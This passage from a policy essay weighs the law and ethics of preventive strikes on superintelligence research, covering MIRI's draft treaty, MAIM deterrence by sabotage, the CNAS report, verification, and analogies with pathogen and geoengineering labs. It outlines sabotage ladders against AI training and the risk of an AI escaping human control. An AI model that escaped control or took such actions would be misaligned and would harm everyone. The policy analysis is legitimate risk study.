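At 90%, the strike does more good than harm in both columns, and at 1% it does so in neither. At 10%, the result depends on how much of the danger the strike removes. If the host state rebuilt in a tunnel within two years, most of the danger might remain, and if it sped up its work in anger, the danger could grow. Anyone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will accept a strike at much lower odds.

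The table doesn't show how the striking states arrived at their figure. Two governments could read the same research and one could honestly put the chance at 90% while the other put it at 1%. Each would find the other's policy monstrous.

### Article XII of the draft treaty

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website has a draft treaty that turns the TIME essay's idea into rules. Article XII covers "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage and seizing chips to military attacks on AI hardware.

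A treaty member may act when there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else, inside or outside the treaty, is working towards ASI or is about to start. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the member must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish a statement of its purpose, the activities and assets it is targeting, and the conditions under which it would stop. It may not use the action to take territory, change a regime or pursue wider military aims. It must stop once the treaty's inspection agency certifies that the work has ended, or once the dangerous chips have been surrendered or destroyed. The treaty's Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and may have measures taken against a member that acted improperly.

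Several of these rules would plausibly reduce retaliation. The public statement serves as an assurance because the host state can learn from it how to end the attack. The ban on regime change rules out the aim that most obviously distinguished the much wider war of 2026 from the limited war of June 2025.

The rules on evidence are weaker. Article XII invokes the right of self-defence and refers to "pre-emptive" action, but it requires only that the forbidden research be imminent, not that an attack be imminent or even intended. Most Protective Actions would therefore be preventive rather than pre-emptive, in the ordinary sense of those words. The member that wants to act also decides whether the evidence is credible, and the Council reviews it only after the data centre has been destroyed. Article XII does not provide compensation for a country whose data centre turns out to have been harmless.

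The proposal protects civilians less than the existing law of war does. Members must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of war also requires an attacker to call off a strike if the expected civilian harm is excessive, even if the mission requires the strike. A treaty cannot release its members from their obligations to civilians of non-member states.

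Under the treaty's one paragraph on retaliation, members "shall not regard measured Protective Actions" by another member as provocative, and may not answer them with reprisals or sanctions. They also agree that an action that meets the requirements is neither aggression nor a justification for using force. So if one member bombs another's secret data centre and the second fires back, the second is responsible for the escalation under the treaty.

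States have accepted something like this before. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but only if its assembly decides to, whereas Article XII lets a single government act alone. A closer parallel, and a warning, is the 1960 treaty that allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey to "take action" to restore Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey relied on it when it invaded in 1974, and people have argued ever since about whether the words covered an invasion. A member of the AI treaty bombed by its rival could similarly dispute the word "measured". It would say that the attack was excessive or the evidence poor, so the paragraph did not apply and it was free to defend itself. The Council's review might eventually settle the point, but the bombed government would have to decide within hours whether to retaliate.

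### What a treaty cannot take from an outsider

The no-reprisals paragraph does not mention non-members, and it could not bind them anyway, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. These states keep their rights under the UN Charter, including the right of self-defence, and the Charter prevails when another treaty conflicts with it.

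Suppose a hundred governments sign the treaty, a nuclear-armed state refuses, and a member bombs that state's data centre. The treaty does not make the bombing lawful, because its members cannot authorise one another to attack a state that hasn't signed. Unless the bombing has another legal basis, it is an armed attack, and the bombed state may use necessary and proportionate force to stop it.

The bombing might have a legal basis in Security Council authorisation or in self-defence. If the Council authorised it, the refuser would have no right to resist. But any of the five permanent members can veto an authorisation, so this basis is unavailable when the data centre belongs to one of them or to a state they choose to protect. Article XII relies on self-defence. Even the generous last-window test for self-defence requires an enemy who is irrevocably committed to attacking, and a laboratory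 about to lose control of its own system is not planning to attack anyone.

Members could not get around this by threatening the refuser into signing, because the same Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if an unlawful threat of force led a state to accept it. A widely accepted treaty might in time help to change customary law, but changing a peremptory norm like the ban on force would need the acceptance of nearly all states.

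The paragraph could still help in a crisis over a refuser that is not a member. A member allied with the refuser would have promised not to treat a proper Protective Action as grounds for force, so it would have a reason to stay out. A state may lawfully give up its option to defend an ally. If the allies kept that promise, the fighting might remain between the attacker and the refuser. That would be a gain, but the refuser would also know about the promise and might rely more heavily on its nuclear weapons.

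### MIRI's second proposal

In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published the agreement by Scher and colleagues. It has the same purpose as the treaty on the book's website but describes in more detail how to bring outsiders in. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. The coalition would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and monitor smaller ones. It would also forbid anyone to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. The H100 is a leading AI chip of recent years, and 16 of them cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

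Scher and colleagues describe enforcement much less bluntly than Yudkowsky did in TIME. The coalition would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. After that, countries could use "other means at their disposal" to delay the development of ASI, which the paper compares to past interventions against states that broke arms-control agreements. This wording does not explicitly call for bombing, but a government outside the coalition could not learn from it what would get it bombed. Yudkowsky spelled out the threat in 2023 because he thought this kind of vagueness can start wars.

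The benefits the coalition offers are a better justification for the softer tone. Outsiders could gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses by joining, so they would miss out on these benefits by refusing, even if nobody threatened them. Article XII, by contrast, contains only penalties. A host state that turns down a fair offer is more to blame for a later crisis than one that was only told to stop.

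Because the limit on chips is low, a company or a university could exceed it without trying to build ASI, and such breaches would far outnumber secret ASI projects. An inspection would be a sensible response to a breach, but treating the breach as proof of a dangerous project would repeat the error of the al-Shifa soil sample.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described it in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argue that if any state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that knowing this should stop states from trying. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower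 could attack without being destroyed in return.

They describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training process, so that the system comes out worse than expected.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling of a data centre or the power plants that supply it.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre.
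5. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or widens the conflict.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the lower rungs of its escalation ladder, such as cyberattacks, should be enough in most cases because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. It also recommends that states explain their ladders to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

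These proposals describe the bid for dominance as the aggressive act and the sabotage as a response to it. They therefore imply that a host state that fires back after losing a data centre is escalating a conflict it began. The host state will naturally say that the conflict began with the sabotage. A court would be more likely to accept the host state's account, because training a large AI system breaks no general rule of international law, whereas wrecking a data centre probably does.

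Critics of MAIM say that it would invite the escalation it is supposed to prevent. The comparison with the Cold War is misleading on this point, because mutual assured destruction threatened a response to a nuclear attack, which nobody could mistake for anything else, while MAIM threatens a response to research, which advances gradually. Each government would have to guess when a rival's ordinary progress had become a bid for dominance, and a government that was falling behind would be tempted to conclude early that it had.

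The state under attack also cannot easily tell how far the attacker intends to escalate. When a power station fails, its government has to work out whether this is a limited move against one data centre or the start of a war. If the sabotage was secret, the government does not know what would make it stop and may blame the wrong country. Two rivals with large AI projects can also both escalate, attacking each other's data centres in turn until one decides it is losing and turns to other means.

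Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered the critics later in 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Their central reply is that the pressure to sabotage comes from the race itself. They argue that a government that believes a rival is about to gain overwhelming power, or to lose control of a system that could kill everyone, will look for ways to stop it whether or not anyone has written a doctrine. Both sides are therefore better off thinking about the limits beforehand, they argue, and the prospect of sabotage gives both a reason to agree on inspections.

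This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM would create the danger. The aftermath of Stuxnet also gives it some support, since Iran's reply, if there was one, was limited to cyberattacks. But it leaves the moral question open. The claim that states will probably sabotage each other's projects is a prediction, and a government cannot excuse an attack by pointing out that somebody predicted it. Officials who have been told that sabotage is a normal part of deterrence may also resort to it sooner, as well as understand it better when it happens to them.

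Another response is to make retaliation less urgent. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, favours making a country's AI ecosystem resilient enough to withstand attacks. A government that can lose a data centre and carry on has more time to find out who was responsible. But it also has less reason to fear sabotage, and MAIM depends on that fear, so a country cannot fully pursue both resilience and MAIM.

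### The CNAS report and the Chinese reaction

Newspapers covered the argument in September 2026, after the Center for a New American Security published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. Stokes writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than ASI. He assumes, without forecasting a date, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how it would change the rivalry between the United States and China.

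Coverage of the CNAS report mixed its recommendations with other options that Stokes discusses. The published list recommends that Washington "conduct a scenario exercise to test when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, set up diplomatic channels with China, and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. The list doesn't mention bombing, though Stokes discusses it elsewhere as an option for a country that has fallen behind. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that he suggests cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as calling missile and bomb attacks the most dangerous option, with "the most escalation risk".

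Stokes went a little further at an online event on 3 September, saying that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He also spoke of policymakers learning to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", as an earlier generation had done with nuclear weapons.

The headlines went further still. TechRadar's has the former official saying "Bomb Chinese data centers", which the report does not recommend. The headline on Wilkins's article, that it is time to "consider" strikes, is closer to the report. Planning for an attack is different from recommending one, since armies plan for many wars that their governments hope to avoid. But a foreign government that reads about the planning may find it hard to rely on that difference.

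An opinion article in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, reacted by calling talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warning that China would "not let this fantasy succeed". It treated Stokes's remark about working backwards as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy from the start, though he seems only to have been describing how officials should learn about a technology. It also cited CNAS's long record of advising the US government and Stokes's time in the White House as reasons to think the idea could become policy. The article is commentary and does not commit the Chinese government to anything, just as a think-tank report does not commit the American government.

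Global Times has a point that such reasoning might extend beyond data centres. If a country may destroy a data centre because of what it could later produce, the same argument covers chip factories, power grids and communications hubs. Data centres are already targets in war. In March 2026 Iran hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though not to stop an AI project.

TechRadar also asks whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres for the same reasons. This is the same objection as Xi's ultimatum, but it is harder to answer here than it was for Yudkowsky, whose coalition would have given up the dangerous research before forbidding it to others. In the case Stokes considers, American companies are trying to build AGI themselves, and the complaint against China is that it might succeed first. A state engaged in the feared activity can hardly argue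 that the activity alone makes a rival liable to attack. It would have to show that China meant to use AGI for aggression or was being far more careless with it.

Stokes treats retaliation as a risk that planners should estimate, but he does not say who would be to blame if China retaliated. The exercise he recommends would require officials to make that estimate before a crisis. It would also leave a record, so if the United States later struck a Chinese data centre and China fired back at an American base in Japan, the officials who had taken part could not claim that nobody had considered that possibility.

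## Does the reasoning about weapons programmes carry over to dangerous research?

The law and ethics of preventive strikes developed around governments that might be building weapons to use against others. An AI laboratory, a virus laboratory or a project to cool the planet can endanger people in other countries even if nobody intends to harm them. This lack of hostile intent changes how much blame each state bears when one uses force to stop the other's activity, though not always in favour of the state being attacked.

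### A danger that nobody intends

If an AI system escapes control and kills everyone, its makers and their government die too. A state that hosts research with this risk is careless or honestly mistaken, so it is less to blame than a government planning to use a bomb. Because it is not planning an attack, it will probably also have a legal right to fire back if another state bombs it.

Research is no less dangerous because the harm is unintended, but a government that intends no harm may be open to persuasion. Warning a hostile government that its bomb would kill its neighbours is useless if it is building the bomb for that purpose, whereas a government whose project would kill its own people has a strong reason to stop once it believes the warning. A state that has good evidence of the danger, but attacks before seriously trying to persuade the other government, therefore has to explain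 why. The excuse that sharing the evidence would have exposed its spies is weaker for AI research than for weapons programmes, because the case that a kind of AI is unsafe rests mostly on science that anyone can publish.

Persuasion may fail if the host state's leaders care more about winning than about safety. Suppose they accept a 10% chance of killing everyone in return for a 90% chance of dominating the world. They share the risk, but they also impose the gamble on eight billion people, most of whom would gain little even if it succeeded. They are taking chances with other people's lives, like the person in Moore's example who sends a jogger across Central Park at night. If the leaders mean to use the AI to conquer their rivals, the reasoning about weapons programmes carries over with little change.

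### When experts disagree

Nobody doubts that a nuclear bomb can destroy a city. Governments argued over what Iran intended and how soon it could act, and inspectors and spies can look for evidence on both points. The dispute about ASI is partly about whether it would be dangerous at all. Two governments could inspect every chip and line of code in a laboratory and still disagree, because they would be predicting the behaviour of a system that does not yet exist.

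A host state that has studied the warnings and found serious researchers who reject them is less to blame than one that ignores a near-consensus. But it must not simply pick the experts it likes. If one engineer in ten thought a bridge was about to fall, the city would close the bridge while it checked. Expert disagreement can likewise be a good reason to pause the research but a poor reason to bomb it, because bombing is certain to kill people and so needs better evidence.

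Disagreement is more dangerous when many governments can act alone. Suppose ten governments are watching a harmless project, and each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging it badly enough to attack. The chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The true figure would be lower, because governments read the same research and talk to one another, so their errors are not independent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. A government whose allies have seen its evidence and do not want to join a strike should suspect that it is the one making the mistake. The same problem affects developers, since the laboratory that builds a risky system will tend to be the one that most underestimates the risk.

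### Two rivals, each with a reason to strike

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, while the other members have promised not to acquire them. Many governments think this unfair, but it gives them a basis for objecting to one country's programme and not another's. No treaty sets out who may build advanced AI, so if the research alone justified force, every state doing it would be a legitimate target for every other.

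If two rivals each run a project with an independent 10% chance of killing everyone, the combined risk is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

| What the striking state believes | Danger if both continue | If it closes its own project | If it destroys the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each project carries a 10% risk | 19% | 10% | 10% |
| Its own carries 2% and the rival's 20% | 22% | 20% | 2% |

In the first row, the state could remove as much danger by closing its own laboratory as by bombing its rival's, and nobody would die. Bombing cannot be necessary until the state has closed its own laboratory. The case for a strike is much stronger in the second row, but the rival probably believes the same thing with the numbers reversed. Each government is a poor judge of its own laboratories, so a government that relies on the second row ought at least to let outsiders test its own project first.

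### What can outsiders see?

A warning needs a line that both sides can recognise. Nuclear inspectors have such lines, such as the enrichment of uranium to about 90%, the usual level for weapons, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) argues that the difficulty of observing AI progress undermines MAIM, the proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Spies can count chips and data centres and estimate computing power, but a better algorithm or more efficient use of data leaves no such trace. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that had cost far less than the leading American ones. Progress may also come in bursts, so a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before a rival has understood the intelligence reports. Spies would also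 have to watch many companies and sites, since at least a dozen laboratories are building advanced models in the United States alone.

Closer monitoring will lead a government to hide its laboratory's work, because a spy who learns enough to judge the laboratory's progress has also learned enough to copy some of it. The government may also spread false reports that make the laboratory look further behind than it is. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistaking this for a race to superintelligence, and ordering sabotage. The United States might equally miss a new design that mattered. He adds that a government has a reason to attack first if it expects to be attacked on suspicion.

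A stockpile of chips is weak evidence that an AI project is dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that one large AI project in ten is a dangerous bid for superintelligence, and that 90% of the dangerous projects and 80% of the harmless ones stockpile chips. Seeing a stockpile then raises the chance that a project is dangerous from 10% to only about 11%, because harmless projects stockpile chips almost as often as dangerous ones.

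DeepSeek is weaker evidence for Arnold than it first appears. R1 roughly matched a model OpenAI had already released, so it showed that a follower could catch up cheaply and unnoticed. Overtaking everyone unnoticed is harder. Deterrence can also work when detection is uncertain, since a government may hold back if its rival would probably notice. Arnold himself thinks MAIM could work with more indicators and clear thresholds for action.

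Until governments agree on such thresholds, most of the responsibility for a mistaken strike would fall on the state that attacked on a guess, because the host state could not have known where to stop. But if the host state had faked its progress reports, it would have helped to cause the mistake, and its complaint would be weaker.

### What could inspectors prove?

In early 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could tolerate, and Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither came from a scientist.

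He considers a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation. Data centres and their power supplies are easy to find, and the agreement could require their operators to hand over records of use. Chips might one day produce proof of how their owners had used them without revealing what they were training. A joint body would compare these records with lists of chips, and ask for a visit if the two did not match.

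Such a system could reveal a large undeclared run on the listed chips. It would reveal little about chips that are missing from the list or held in a third country. It also could not show that a declared run was safe, which is what a frightened neighbour most wants to know. Daley claims only that the system would provide warning, and that both sides might want this if neither expects a lasting lead; a state that expects one soon has no reason to warn others.

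Inspection also gives away secrets. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses. He thinks AI makes this worse, because an inspector with better software can catch more cheating but also infer more secrets from the same records. If the host state then withholds more to protect itself, doubts about its compliance return.

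An honest laboratory has good reasons to refuse full access, so its refusal is weak evidence of danger. Refusing to say how many chips it has would be more suspicious, because a count reveals much less. If the striking state demands access in Shenzhen that it would never allow in California, the other side can reasonably doubt that it is negotiating in good faith.

### Where the US–China talks stand

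The United States and China have begun to talk, but nothing they have announced would settle a dispute over a dangerous project. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not mean the talks are about ASI. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

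In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings. He said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later the US tightened its limits on Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips. China objected, but Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

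Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the meeting. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check it. Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

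The incident channel could still be valuable. If a Chinese data centre caught fire, Beijing could use the channel to ask Washington about the fire before deciding that it was sabotage. But the two governments have announced no limit on research and no right to inspect, so if either bombed the other's laboratory, it could not say that its rival had broken a promise made in these talks.

### Data centres as targets

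Most advanced AI comes from private companies, which train it in commercial buildings. A host state may be responsible for a danger that a private company creates, as Canada was for the smelter at Trail. But its government may know less about a company's work than it would about its own weapons programme, so a foreign government should raise any complaint with the host government first. The host state can send officials to switch the machines off, which is far less dangerous than a foreign air raid. If it refuses despite good evidence, it takes on much more of the blame.

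The known attacks on data centres in 2026 give some idea of what a strike intended to stop AI research would do, though none of them had that aim. They took place in wars that had begun for other reasons.

On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged one in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes*, millions of people could not pay for a taxi, order food or check their bank balance. In September Amazon said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the sites.

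Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the data centres supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities", according to Lawfare. If that was true, Iran might have been entitled to attack them. A civilian building becomes a military target when it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer quoted by The Intercept, says that a data centre used solely or mainly for military purposes qualifies. However, American rules require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on American bases unless they have special permission, according to Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*. A researcher at Georgia Tech suggests that Iran may instead have wanted to punish the UAE for its ties with Washington.

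Even when a target is military, the attacker must weigh the harm to civilians. The rule lists deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, and lawyers disagree about whether a week without banking counts. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, argues that data centres should not be lawful targets, but also wants governments and companies to take precautions to keep them from becoming lawful targets. Asking for precautions seems fair, since a company that puts an army's targeting software in the same building as a bank's records endangers the bank's customers.

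In October Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the attack as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. But whether the buildings were lawful targets depends on whether they served the Russian war effort, not on Russia's earlier strikes. The sites also housed supercomputers with American chips that Russia will struggle to replace. Losing them will probably set back Russian AI, but Russia is so far behind that the loss will hardly affect the global race.

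Two of the Yandex sites ran both everyday cloud services and AI. A state that bombed a similar building to stop a training run would cut off the same payments and maps. Building data centres far from cities, as *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends, would protect the neighbours from the blast, but it would not help city residents whose banks used the servers. Reserving some buildings for AI training would help more.

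The benefit of a strike may also be smaller than it looks. Most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. An AI company could likewise keep a copy of a half-trained model in another country. Bombing would destroy its chips, but the delay would depend on how easily the company could rent or buy more. A shorter delay would make the strike harder to justify.

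Companies caught up in a war may have to bear their own losses. Tech Policy Press compares them with a telegraph company whose cables the United States cut during its war with Spain in 1898. A tribunal later held that the United States owed the company nothing, because cutting the cables was a legitimate act of war. That reasoning would not protect a state that bombed a laboratory in peacetime without a legal right to use force. The laboratory's government would have a strong claim for the damage, but probably no court could hear it.

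### Pathogen laboratories

Research on dangerous germs shares many features with research on ASI. An accident could spread across borders and would probably kill people near the laboratory first. Scientists disagree about which experiments are worth the risk. In 2011, two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, made a deadly bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets. Some researchers thought this would help them prepare for a pandemic, and others thought it might start one. The United States stopped funding certain experiments of this kind from 2014 to 2017 while it worked out new rules.

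Outsiders also find it hard to learn what a laboratory is doing. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. American officials suspected what had happened, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat until Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate like the IAEA that could have settled the question.

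That gap also makes false accusations hard to refute. In March 2022, ten days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Russian defence ministry claimed to have found evidence of a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories that the Pentagon had funded. The United States had supported public-health laboratories there since 2005, as part of its work to secure dangerous materials in former Soviet states. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that she knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Several Russian biologists who read the ministry's documents said the work described in them was ordinary public-health work. In November Russia asked the Council to investigate, and only China voted with it.

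The accusation would have been a poor justification for the war even if it had been true. A secret weapons programme would have broken the convention, but it would not have been an armed attack. The timing also suggests that Russia did not invade because of the laboratories. It had made similar accusations about a laboratory in Georgia in 2018, but Vladimir Putin did not mention laboratories in the speech announcing the invasion, and Russia gave them as a reason only after the war had begun.

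Fighting near a laboratory that holds dangerous pathogens can release the very pathogens the attacker says it fears. The World Health Organization advised Ukraine to destroy its most dangerous samples in case shelling let them escape. The Russian ministry presented the destruction of samples as a cover-up. An AI laboratory is a safer target in this respect, because bombing a data centre does not release the system being trained there.

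### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the earth by reflecting sunlight, most likely with aircraft that release tiny particles high in the atmosphere. No state does this on a large scale. Suppose that a poor, hot country starts doing so because heatwaves are killing its people, and another state fears losing its own rainfall. That fear would have some basis, since in 2013 Jim Haywood and colleagues used climate models to show that releasing particles only in the northern hemisphere could cause drought in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara.

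The first country means no harm and has a much better reason for its programme than most host states do. But it would know about the risk to others, so it would owe them consultation and perhaps money, and it would be careless if it ignored a safer way of releasing the particles. The programme could hardly be secret, because other states could see the aircraft and measure the haze by satellite. It would be harder to establish whether the programme had caused a particular drought or the rains would have failed anyway, so a government could go to war over a natural drought while sincerely believing that it was defending its farmers.

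Stopping a large programme by force could also be worse than leaving it alone. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two. If they had been offsetting a lot of warming, temperatures would then climb much faster than they would have without the programme. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that states could guard against this with spare equipment, and that many governments would want to restart an interrupted programme. If those efforts failed, the attacker would be responsible for deaths from heat around the world. It could not blame those deaths on anyone's retaliation, because its own strike would have directly caused them.

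An early attack would avoid that disaster, but at that stage the programme has done little damage and there is still time to bargain, so it is hard to call force a last resort. If the objecting state was a large emitter of greenhouse gases, it would also have helped cause the heat, and so would have trouble pleading necessity. The hot country could fairly ask it to cut its emissions before using force.
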